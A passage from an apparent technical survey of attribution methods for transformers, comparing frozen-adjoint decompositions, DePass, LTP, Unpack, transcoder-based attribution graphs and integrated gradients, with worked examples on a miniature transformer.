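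Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the frozen adjoint as a replacement for the gradient inside existing explanation methods. On 1,000 photographs with three image classifiers, it did better than the gradient in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation. But two of the classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG, use ReLU, for which the frozen adjoint and the gradient are the same. To get a different direction, they replaced the hard on–off gates with smooth ones in the backward pass only. The gains on those two networks therefore come from the smoothing, which also means the contributions no longer sum exactly to the logit. The third classifier, a transformer called PVT, is a cleaner test because its gates are already smooth and the researchers left them unchanged. On PVT, repeatedly moving the image along the frozen adjoint gave better explanations than moving it along the gradient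 on all five main measures.

### Different things to hold fixed

The miniature transformer shows how much the split depends on what we fix. With v fixed at 2, the stream after attention is h = u + 2u = 3u. The MLP adds max(0, h − 2), which we can make linear in two natural ways.

We can fix the neuron's slope, which is 1 because the neuron is on. The MLP then adds h − 2, so y = 2h − 2 = 6u − 2. At u = 1, this gives u a score of 6, v a score of 0 and the bias a score of −2. We can instead fix the ratio of the MLP's output to its input, which is 1/3. The MLP then adds h/3, so y = 4h/3 = 4u, which gives u a score of 4 and v a score of 0, with no bias term.

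| Path | Slope fixed | Ratio fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Skip both blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Attention only | 2 | 2 |
| MLP only | 1 | 1/3 |
| Attention, then MLP | 2 | 2/3 |
| MLP bias | −2 | none |
| Sum | 4 | 4 |

Both columns are exact. The first lists the neuron's threshold as a separate term, while the second spreads it over the signals that reach the neuron. Someone who reads only the token scores therefore sees 6 in one column and 4 in the other for the same computation.

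The same choice arises for smooth activations even without a bias. In the earlier SiLU example, fixing the slope instead of the gate leaves a constant of −0.42 in addition to the input's score.

In both versions v gets nothing, although it determines the attention weight that accounts for most of the output. We could equally well fix the value u inside the product uv and let v vary. With the MLP's slope fixed, that gives y = 2u + 2v − 2. Then u gets 2, v gets 4 and the bias gets −2, which also sum to 4.

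### Four implementations

Golden's method keeps the whole map. Three others aim at scores for tokens or components. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split the residual stream into components and push them forward through the frozen network. Layer-wise target propagation (LTP), the method of Jantsch and colleagues, pulls the target back in a single backward pass. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, present Unpack, which passes credit back from one component to the next. (This is a different Chen from the one who developed the jet expansions.)

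| Method | Credit through an attention head | Credit through an MLP | Do the scores sum to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | Values only | Gate fixed | Yes, in models without biases |
| DePass | Values only | Softmax share of each neuron's output | Yes |
| LTP | Half values, a quarter each for queries and keys | Half up, half gate | No |
| Unpack | A third each for values, queries and keys | In proportion to contributions to the neuron's input | No |

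DePass can start from any split of the stream, such as one component for each input token. Each component passes through the fixed normalisation and attention separately. At an MLP, DePass calculates how much each component contributes to a neuron's input, takes the exponential of each contribution, and shares out the neuron's output in proportion. The shares add up to one, so the components add up to the real stream. For "The capital of France is" with the target "Paris", "capital" contributes 8.94 to the logit, "France" contributes 5.06, and the contributions of all the tokens sum to the full logit of about 17.1. The published equations have no bias terms, so a model with biases needs an extra component to hold them.

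In the miniature transformer, the original stream contributes 1 to the neuron's input and attention contributes 2. DePass therefore gives them shares of about 0.27 and 0.73, compared with 1/3 and 2/3 under the fixed ratio. A third component that contributed nothing would still get 0.09 of the neuron's output, because the exponential of zero is 1.

The softmax rule also makes the scores depend on how we group the tokens. In an example from Hong and colleagues, "Catalonia" is two tokens, which score 6.16 and 1.27. If we treat them as one component from the start, the word scores 6.38, whereas a linear rule would give it the sum of the two scores, 7.43. Most other words score slightly higher after the merge, and the total is about 26.2 either way.

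Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule has a "heuristic origin" and defend it by its results. On factual prompts, removing the 10% of tokens the softmax rule ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer by 80.8%. The drop was 59.4% with a rule that splits each neuron's activation linearly, and 64.8% with another normalisation. All three rules distribute all of each neuron's output, so completeness is no reason to prefer one over another.

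### Crediting the routing

The argument for leaving out queries and keys is that each attribution score then has a clear meaning. It measures how much of the logit came from the content that heads moved from each token, with their attention weights held fixed. One can separately study why a head attended to a token by making the attention score the target of a second attribution. Attribution graphs built from replacement models and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation also hold attention weights fixed.

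This defence is weaker for tasks that depend mainly on which tokens the model attends to. A standard example is indirect object identification, where a model completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Kevin Wang and others had earlier traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, does this. Some attention heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice, others use that information to suppress the repeated name, and a last group copies a name to the output. The suppressing heads act on the queries of the copying heads and so change which name those heads attend to. A split with fixed attention gives the suppressing heads no credit for this, because it passes no attribution back through the queries.

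LTP includes the routing by averaging decompositions that hold different quantities fixed. A gated neuron multiplies an up value by a gate value. Holding the gate value fixed assigns the whole output to the up side, while holding both the up value and the ratio of the gate's output to its input fixed assigns it to the gate side. Each version recovers the full output, so any weighted average of them does too. LTP weights them equally, which assigns half the output to each side.

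We treat the product uv in the miniature transformer the same way, with the MLP's slope fixed, and average (6, 0) with (2, 4). This gives u a score of 4 and v a score of 2. With the bias of −2, the sum is still 4.

The approach runs into trouble at the softmax in attention. A softmax gives positive weights even when every score is zero, so the ratio of output to input is not a stable quantity. For queries and keys, LTP therefore uses the true derivative of the softmax. Let vⱼ be the value at position j, v̄ᵢ the average of the values under the attention weights of position i, and t′ the target after LTP has pulled it back to the head's values. The sensitivity to the score sᵢⱼ is

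δᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ (vⱼ − v̄ᵢ) · t′

and the total that passes through the queries is the sum of δᵢⱼsᵢⱼ over j. The keys carry the same total. In general, neither total equals the head's contribution to the logit. If all the scores are equal, for instance, the deviations from the average cancel and both totals are zero. The head then loses the half of its credit that LTP had assigned to queries and keys.

Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks completeness and put the loss at about 2.3% per layer. They describe this as a small proportion, but it accumulates across layers. Their main test model has 32 layers, and losing 2.3% of the logit at each would add up to about 74%. At the input, the normalised gap between the sum of the scores and the logit averaged 0.73, where 0 would mean that the scores add up to the logit. LTP comes closer than gradient times input, which had a gap of 1.01, but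 its token scores still leave most of the logit unaccounted for.

Unpack first splits a head's credit among the positions it attended to. It then divides each position's credit equally among the value, the query and the key, and splits each of these shares among earlier components in proportion to their contributions to that vector. For an MLP, it splits the credit among the neurons, then among the components that supplied each neuron's input.

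Unpack also holds the attention weights and activations fixed, but it doesn't compute a frozen adjoint. Its first step measures contributions along the target direction. Later steps measure them along the vector written by the component being decomposed, even if the target depends on only part of that vector.

Suppose a head writes (3, 4) to the residual stream, with (3, 0) coming from one token and (0, 4) from another, and a later neuron reads only the first coordinate. When Unpack passes the neuron's credit back to the head, it splits the value part of that credit in proportion to the inner product of each token's contribution with (3, 4). These inner products are 9 and 16, so the second token gets 64% of the value part despite having no effect on the neuron, whereas a frozen adjoint would give it nothing.

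Chen and colleagues compared Unpack's rule with one that splits credit by attention weight or activation alone. Heads often put a lot of weight on the first token of a prompt while taking almost no content from it. That token got the highest score on 32% of their indirect-object prompts with the simpler rule, and on none with Unpack's.

### Unpack's missing credit

Unpack divides credit in proportion to signed contributions, so scores can become large when the contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 3 and −2, the sum is 1, and one unit of credit becomes 3 units for one component and −2 for the other. Over many layers, such scores can grow without limit. Unpack therefore divides by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which is 4 in this case. The components then get 0.75 and −0.5, which add up to 0.25, so three quarters of the credit is lost. This minimum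 applies whenever the positive and negative contributions each make up more than a tenth of the absolute total.

The version without it conserves credit exactly, but when Chen and colleagues tested that version on 15 short prompts, its token rankings were no better than chance. The nonzero settings they tried all did better, and about equally well.

Unpack also omits biases, which both model families in the experiments, GPT-2 and Pythia, have. The credits at the start therefore fall short of the target by whatever the biases contribute directly to it. Leaving out a bias inside an MLP doesn't lose credit, because its share goes to the other inputs to the neuron, as happened with the threshold in the fixed-ratio version of the miniature transformer.

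Unpack splits either the logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, or the difference between two logits. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the model's predictions, so splitting a raw logit would mostly explain an arbitrary offset.

Unpack prunes credits smaller than 0.001 only when it lists individual paths. It calculates token scores by a separate procedure with no threshold, so the credits of the listed paths may not add up to the token score.

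Scores for components inside the network sum exactly to the logit only across a complete cut, with the bias included. In the miniature transformer with v and the slope fixed, the attention output has a score of 4, including its direct effect and its effect through the MLP. The stream that bypasses attention has a score of 2, and adding the bias of −2 gives the logit of 4. Adding the MLP's own score of 1 as well would count part of the output twice. When a method such as LTP ranks all heads and neurons by their full effects, the scores therefore don't sum to the logit, even if each one is exact.

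### Cost

With a linear rule, one backward pass can score every token for one logit. DePass's softmax rule is not linear in the components, so DePass cannot use a single backward pass. It has to carry each component forward, and the compute it needs grows with the number of components. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 14,000 neurons, so scoring them all takes many batches of forward passes.

Jantsch and colleagues timed both methods on that model. For short factual prompts, LTP took 5 seconds and DePass 15. For a reading-comprehension dataset with longer texts, LTP took 129 seconds and DePass 5,452. Memory use was similar.

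Golden's full map is much larger than a list of scores, with a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix for each token in Llama 3.2 3B. Computing it for eight tokens takes about 10 seconds on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. For longer prompts, Golden computes only the leading directions of each matrix. With one direction per token, this has worked for just over 400 tokens on an 80 GB GPU. Someone who needs only the token scores for one logit can skip computing the matrices and backpropagate that logit's direction through the same frozen network.

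Unpack needs one forward pass and no gradients, but the number of interaction scores it computes grows with the square of the number of layers. Listing paths takes much more computation as depth increases, so in deep models Unpack can miss paths that receive little credit.

### What the experiments found

Golden studied the structure of the full map. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". A few directions account for nearly all of each token's matrix. They correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side, and to plausible continuations such as "most" and "first" on the output side. Token scores alone would not show which features of a word the model used.

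Hong and colleagues used DePass to find misleading words in prompts. They trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content in the model's internal state, traced the classifier's output back to the input tokens, and removed the tokens that contributed most. On a test with false statements in the prompt, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 3.3% to 59.2%, close to the 60.6% it reached without the false statements. An earlier method, which removes the tokens whose internal states look untruthful, reached 16.0%. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better than the earlier method in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both exceptions were Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions.

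Jantsch and colleagues tested token rankings by blanking out the highest-ranked tokens and, separately, by keeping only those tokens. Their score is the area under the probability curve for keeping tokens minus the area under the curve for blanking them out, so higher is better. With Llama-3.1-8B, LTP scored 28.1 on factual prompts, 74.8 on reading comprehension and 30.2 on film reviews, while DePass scored 16.3, 59.2 and −15.8. But DePass beat LTP by 20.5 to 15.8 on factual prompts with Qwen3-4B, and plain averaged attention beat LTP by 31.9 to 26.3 on film reviews with Llama-2-7B.

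Chen and colleagues checked Unpack against the known mechanism for identifying indirect objects. The suppressing heads had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the queries of the heads that copy a name, and Unpack found them every time. Their median rank among the inputs to the keys was only 10. This agrees with the earlier finding that the suppressing heads act through the queries.

These rankings leave out heads in the first layer, which get high credit whether or not they matter for the task. When Chen and colleagues changed the prompts so that no name repeated, the share of credit for one duplicate-detecting head in a later layer fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, while a first-layer head's share rose from 13.9% to 14.4%. On the original prompts alone, the first-layer head would look more important.

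Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weight on routing. When LTP passes credit only through the values and the up side, it is an ordinary frozen decomposition, and its sum is exact in a model without biases. On film reviews, this frozen version scored 27.4, the equal split 38.3, and routing alone 6.5. The equal split scored 30.2 in the main comparison, so these figures are comparable only with each other. For ranking heads and neurons on the indirect-object task, the frozen version scored 30.0, the equal split 87.7, and a version with 70% of the weight on routing 113.5.

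Every way of weighting the credit at the MLP is equally complete, but the choice of weighting still made a large difference to the scores. Giving the gate 90% of the credit instead of half raised the indirect-object score from 87.7 to 153.4. On film reviews, giving the gate all the credit lowered the score from 38.3 to 32.4.

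## Attribution graphs from replacement models

An attribution split over neurons is hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To build an attribution graph, researchers therefore replace the MLP blocks with a trained substitute made of parts that are easier to interpret, then trace attribution from one part to the next.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide MLP that learns to imitate one of the model's MLP blocks while using only a few of its own neurons at a time. In the version of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, it computes

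a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec a + b_dec

where x is the input to the MLP block. Each entry of a is the activation of one "feature". The feature's row of W_enc, its encoder vector, determines how strongly it responds to x. Its column of W_dec, its decoder vector, is what it adds to the output for each unit of activation. Training minimises the squared error of the output plus a penalty on the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

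Sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool, reconstruct an internal state from itself. They show what the residual stream contains, but not how an MLP changes it, so the link between a feature before an MLP and one after it runs through thousands of neurons and varies with the prompt. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature s to a later feature t at the same token is

aₛ × (decₛ · encₜ)

apart from the normalisation scale. Only aₛ depends on the prompt, and the inner product comes straight from the weights. Interpretability doesn't seem to suffer. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

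*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs, because models often amplify the same signal in several consecutive layers. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1.

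Unlike the frozen decompositions, this method needs training that takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on a typical token. When it replaced all the MLPs, the model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model had completed correctly, but with less than 80% confidence.

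### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

The replacement model can explain an output only if it reproduces it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the original model on the prompt and record, at each layer and position, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. They add this difference back as a constant, called an error term, and hold attention weights and normalisation scales at their observed values. This "local replacement model" matches every logit of the original on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the features' activation functions.

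To find what drives a target feature t, we start from its encoder vector and pull it back through the frozen computation. The backward pass goes through the residual stream and the attention heads but stops at MLP outputs. Let gˡ be the vector that reaches the output of layer l at the source's position. The edge from feature s to feature t is then

A(s→t) = aₛ Σₗ decₛˡ · gˡ

where decₛˡ is what s writes to layer l per unit of activation, and the sum runs over the layers between source and target. For a token embedding or an error term, the edge is its inner product with the pulled-back vector at the same place. To explain a logit, we start from the unembedding vector instead of an encoder vector.

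One edge therefore covers all residual paths from s to t that skip blocks or go through attention heads. A path through another MLP appears as two or more edges joined by features. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target.

The edges add up because the stream that t reads is a sum of embeddings, feature outputs, error terms and constant biases, each carried forward by the same linear map. Taking the inner product with the encoder vector gives

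pre-activation of t = feature edges + embedding edges + error edges + bias

where the pre-activation is the number that enters the activation function. The bias term includes the target's own encoder bias and the effect of any constants added earlier in the network.

In the miniature transformer, suppose a transcoder has one feature with an encoder weight of 1 and a bias of −2, like the real neuron, but a decoder weight of 0.8 instead of 1. At h = 3 its activation is 1, so it writes 0.8 and leaves an error of 0.2. With v fixed at 2, the edges are:

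| Target | From u | From the feature | From the error | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's pre-activation | 3 | none | none | −2 | 1 |
| Output y | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |

Both totals are exact. But an error term has no incoming edges, so we cannot trace its 0.2 back to u or anything else.

### Adding up all the routes

Edges measure direct effects, whereas a ranking of nodes should also count indirect ones. Let A be the matrix of edge weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of A² adds up the products of weights along all two-edge routes from a source to a target, A³ does the same for three edges, and so on. The total is

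B = A + A² + A³ + ⋯ = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The series I + A + A² + ⋯ ends after finitely many terms because edges only lead forward through the network, so no path can be longer than the graph's depth. Multiplying the series by I − A cancels every term except I, which confirms the formula.

Multiplying raw edge weights would count the activation of each intermediate feature twice, so we first divide each row by its total. Each entry is then the source's share of the target. If we keep the signs and treat the bias as a source, B splits the logit exactly. In the miniature transformer, u has a direct share of 0.75 in y, and the feature has a share of 0.2. Since u has a share of 3 in the feature, u's total share in y is 0.75 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.35.

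Ameisen and colleagues instead take absolute values before dividing, which changes the result:

| Starting point | Signed shares | Absolute shares |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1.35 | 0.87 |
| Bias of −2 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| Error term | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

Multiplied by y = 4, the signed column gives 5.4, −1.6 and 0.2. The frozen map with the slope fixed gave 6 and −2, and the difference is the fifth of the neuron's output that now sits in the error term. The absolute column no longer splits the output, and it makes the bias look like a small positive influence. (The published graphs have no bias node, so u would get 0.95 there.)

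Absolute shares have the advantage of always lying between 0 and 1. Signed shares can become huge when contributions nearly cancel, a problem Unpack addresses with its minimum divisor. An absolute share equals the probability that a random walk backward from the target, choosing each incoming edge in proportion to its size, passes through the source.

Normalizing absolute contributions hides cancellation. If two sources contribute 10 and −9 to a feature, they get shares of 0.53 and 0.47, just as they would if both contributions were positive. A source can rank near the top even if its two routes to the logit cancel exactly, leaving it with no net effect.

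The shares sum to one only across the starting points, not across all nodes, because a random walk passes through several features on its way back and is counted at each. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma et al., 2026) notes the same double counting in its "MassFlow" score, which also omits negative edges.

Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph using these influence scores. By default, they keep the nodes that make up about 80% of the total influence on the logits, then the edges that make up 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default leaves 55 nodes, while a node threshold of 95% leaves 236. After pruning, the remaining edges into a feature no longer sum to its pre-activation.

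### How much the error terms carry

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of incoming edge weight that comes from features and tokens, averaged over target nodes in proportion to their influence on the logit. (This sense of "completeness" differs from the one used so far.) The replacement score is stricter, measuring the share of influence on the logit that traces back to tokens rather than to error terms.

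For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report:

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence starts at error terms, compared with 63% for ordinary transcoders. Their completeness scores are almost equal because both kinds lose about the same share of influence to error terms at each step, but ordinary transcoders have longer routes and so lose more in total. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average route had 2.3 edges with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Losing 20% at each of 2.3 steps would leave about 0.60 of the influence, and losing 22% at each of 3.7 steps would leave about 0.40. Both are close to the reported replacement scores, though the route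 lengths come from a different prompt.

Results are much worse for some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

### DifFRACT: biases and errors in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to diffusion transformers, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it over several steps. The paper's main model, FLUX.1[schnell], takes four steps. Its first 19 blocks keep separate residual streams for the prompt and the image, and attention passes information between them. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each stream in 16 of these blocks, with the current step as an additional input.

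Each graph explains the pre-activation h* of one feature at one position and one step, not the whole image. Unlike the activation, the pre-activation remains informative when the feature is off.

This architecture adds constants in many places, including the attention projections and the shifts after each normalisation. Mazur and colleagues trace the effect of each one on the target and collect them in a single number, b_eff. The identity is then

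h* − b_eff = feature edges + error edges + input edges

In the miniature transformer, the pre-activation h* is 1 and b_eff is −2, so the edges sum to 3. Treating that sum as the pre-activation would overstate it by a factor of three.

The transcoders' decoder biases could go into the error edges instead, and the identity would still be exact. Mazur and colleagues put them in b_eff so that an error edge measures only what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The share of errors in a graph therefore depends partly on where the biases are assigned.

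In the pruned graphs for image features, features contributed 46% of h* − b_eff, errors 30% and inputs 12%. Thresholds and pruning removed the rest. In the graphs for text features, features contributed 84%. The errors include contributions from features that Mazur and colleagues did not trace further, because they limit each graph to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100. These percentages are not directly comparable with the replacement scores for language models, which use absolute weights along whole routes.

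The graphs show influence shifting from the prompt to the image during generation. Across 20 image features, the text stream's share of absolute attribution fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Intervention results were consistent with this shift. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

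The signs of the edges also proved useful. One text feature is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features, an inhibitory role that a graph with only positive edges would not have shown. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed only the dog features, a cat replaced the dog in 1 of 36 images. When they also inverted this text feature, a cat replaced the dog in 36.1% of images. They suppressed the dog features less strongly in the second case, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inverting the text feature.

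### Does the model work the same way?

The sums are exact for the replacement model, but we can infer little about the original model from this. The error terms make the sum exact for any transcoder, even one that always outputs zero, just as the remainder makes a jet expansion exact.

A small error on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the replacement matches the model on other inputs. Suppose a transcoder for the miniature transformer has a feature with activation h/3, no bias and a decoder weight of 1. At h = 3 it writes 1, as the real neuron does, so the error term is zero. If u is lowered to 2/3 while v stays at 2, then h = 2. The replacement predicts y = 2 + 2/3, but the real neuron switches off and y is 2. Training on many inputs would rule out this transcoder, but two functions that agree on all the training data can still differ elsewhere.

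Merging layers can also hide part of the model's mechanism. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model really does this, the shorter cross-layer graph omits those steps.

Ameisen and colleagues answer this objection by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. The scores are unsigned, so this test compares only the sizes of the effects.

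Because attention stayed fixed during the interventions, a feature's direct effect on another feature is almost guaranteed to match the edge between them. The intervention test is therefore easier to pass than it sounds, and only effects that travel through intermediate features really test the graph.

A harder test applied the same change to the original model and the local replacement and compared how their internal states responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the response. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the replacement's normalisation scales are fixed and cannot shrink a disturbance as the original model's normalisation would.

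Tests of specific mechanisms gave better but imperfect results. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95, and its graph has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, like 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. In many such experiments, Ameisen and colleagues had to push features well past zero to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. The results therefore support the broad outline of a mechanism more than the individual edge weights.

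### Explaining the attention weights

These tests also hold attention fixed, so they can't reveal a mistake about why a head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" supports the answer "Sally", but not that heads attended to it because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option, but not to how the model identified that option as correct.

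Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible extension. An attention score is the inner product of a query and a key, and with the normalisation scales fixed, each is a sum over the sources in its stream. Leaving out biases and a constant scale factor, the score is

Σₛ Σᵣ qₛ · kᵣ

where qₛ is the part of the query that comes from source s, and kᵣ is the part of the key that comes from source r. This is an exact sum, but over pairs. A hundred sources on each side give 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. It also explains only one score, whereas the softmax computes each attention weight from all of them.

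LTP and Unpack credit queries and keys separately instead of in pairs, but neither conserves the total. Mazur and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed and leave attributing them to future work.

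## Integrated gradients

The methods so far use the gradient, or a frozen copy of the computation, at a single input. Integrated gradients (IG) instead averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, so its scores sum to the change in output however nonlinear the network is.

### The formula and its total

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

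IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integral is the average of the derivative along that line.

To prove completeness, let g(α) be the output at the point that α specifies. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ

so the sum of all the scores is the integral of g′ from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that integral is g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′).

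For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0 despite the earlier rise. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the IG score is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

The proof requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere on the line. It still holds if the line crosses a ReLU's threshold at isolated points, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software returns a number there anyway. If a program computes the maximum as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, all the attribution goes to x₂, but swapping the two inputs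 in that formula moves it all to x₁.

The scores are also unstable near this line. x₁ gets all the credit at (1, 0.999) and x₂ gets it all at (0.999, 1), although the output is the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that limiting how fast the gradient changes with the input also limits how fast the scores change. Networks with ReLU or max functions have no such guarantee.

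### One change, many routes

In the miniature transformer, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) has u = α and v = 2α. The stream after attention is h = α + 2α², which reaches the neuron's threshold of 2 at α ≈ 0.78. The neuron doubles both derivatives from there on, so we can add its part as a second integral:

u: ∫₀¹ (1 + 2α) dα + ∫₀.₇₈¹ (1 + 2α) dα ≈ 2 + 0.61 = 2.61

v: 2 ∫₀¹ α dα + 2 ∫₀.₇₈¹ α dα ≈ 1 + 0.39 = 1.39

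The scores sum to 4, whereas gradient times input gave 6 and 4. The sum needs no bias term because the neuron's threshold is the same at both ends of the line and so doesn't contribute to the change.

The same proof works for any curve from the baseline to the input if we multiply each derivative by the change in its own input along the curve. If we raise v to 2 and then u to 1, u gets all 4, because changing v has no effect while u is 0. If we raise u first, it adds 1 to y, and raising v then adds 3. Since u has a larger effect when v is higher, u gets a score between 1 and 4 on every curve where neither input ever falls.

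Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 for u and 1.5 for v. These are their Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff. With n inputs, the rule is to switch them one at a time from baseline to actual value and average each input's effect over all n! orders.

IG and the Shapley value both give u a score of 2 and v a score of 1 for the attention part of the example, u + uv. They differ only on the neuron's output of 1. The Shapley value splits it equally because the neuron stays off unless both inputs have changed. IG gives u 0.61 because u has the larger share of the slope in the last part of the line, where the neuron is on.

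IG and the Shapley value can differ much more. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, an example from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit, in proportion to its exponent, while the Shapley value gives each input half. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

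IG needs much less computation, between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations by their estimate. An exact Shapley value needs the output for every combination of baseline and actual inputs, which is 1,024 combinations for ten tokens and about a million for twenty. These mixed inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Points on IG's line have a similar problem because they blend two embeddings and usually don't correspond to any word.

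### What singles out the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues justify IG by a list of axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores.
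- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

IG satisfies all of them wherever the integral exists. It is implementation invariant because it uses only the gradient of f, which depends on the function and not on how a network computes it. It is sensitive because unchanged features score zero, so when only one feature changes, completeness gives it the whole difference in f. Gradient times input fails sensitivity, as the flat function above shows. Layer-wise relevance propagation fails implementation invariance, as does DeepLIFT, a less compute-intensive alternative that propagates finite changes backward.

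Sarpong and Commey mention a theorem that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. That set must include a requirement other than sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness, since IG meets all three.

The 2017 paper also makes the stronger claim that completeness by itself implies sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is true for IG and other methods whose paths never reverse the direction of any input, but not in general. In the miniature transformer, suppose the baseline is (1, 0), so that only v differs from the input (1, 2), and the path lowers u to 0, raises v to 2, then raises u back to 1. The output falls from 1 to 0, stays at 0 while v rises, then rises to 4. So u gets −1 + 4 = 3 and v, the only input that differs, gets 0, even though the scores have the correct sum.

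The argument for integrating along a straight line had two steps, and both needed correction. Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some curve, satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy. They relied on Friedman's cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that the total cost never falls when someone demands more and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, so the theorem doesn't apply, as Lundstrom and colleagues show. They also show that the claim is false if "path methods" means the methods in Friedman's theorem, whose paths never double back, and averages of those methods.

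For example, a route in the miniature transformer can raise v to 3 while u is 0, raise u to 1, and then lower v to 2. The output goes from 0 to 6 and back to 4, so u gets 6 and v gets −2, even though a higher v never reduces y between baseline and input. Raising v further before lowering it makes both scores arbitrarily large in magnitude. To rule this out, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls along any route from baseline to input that never doubles back. With this axiom, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over routes that never double back.

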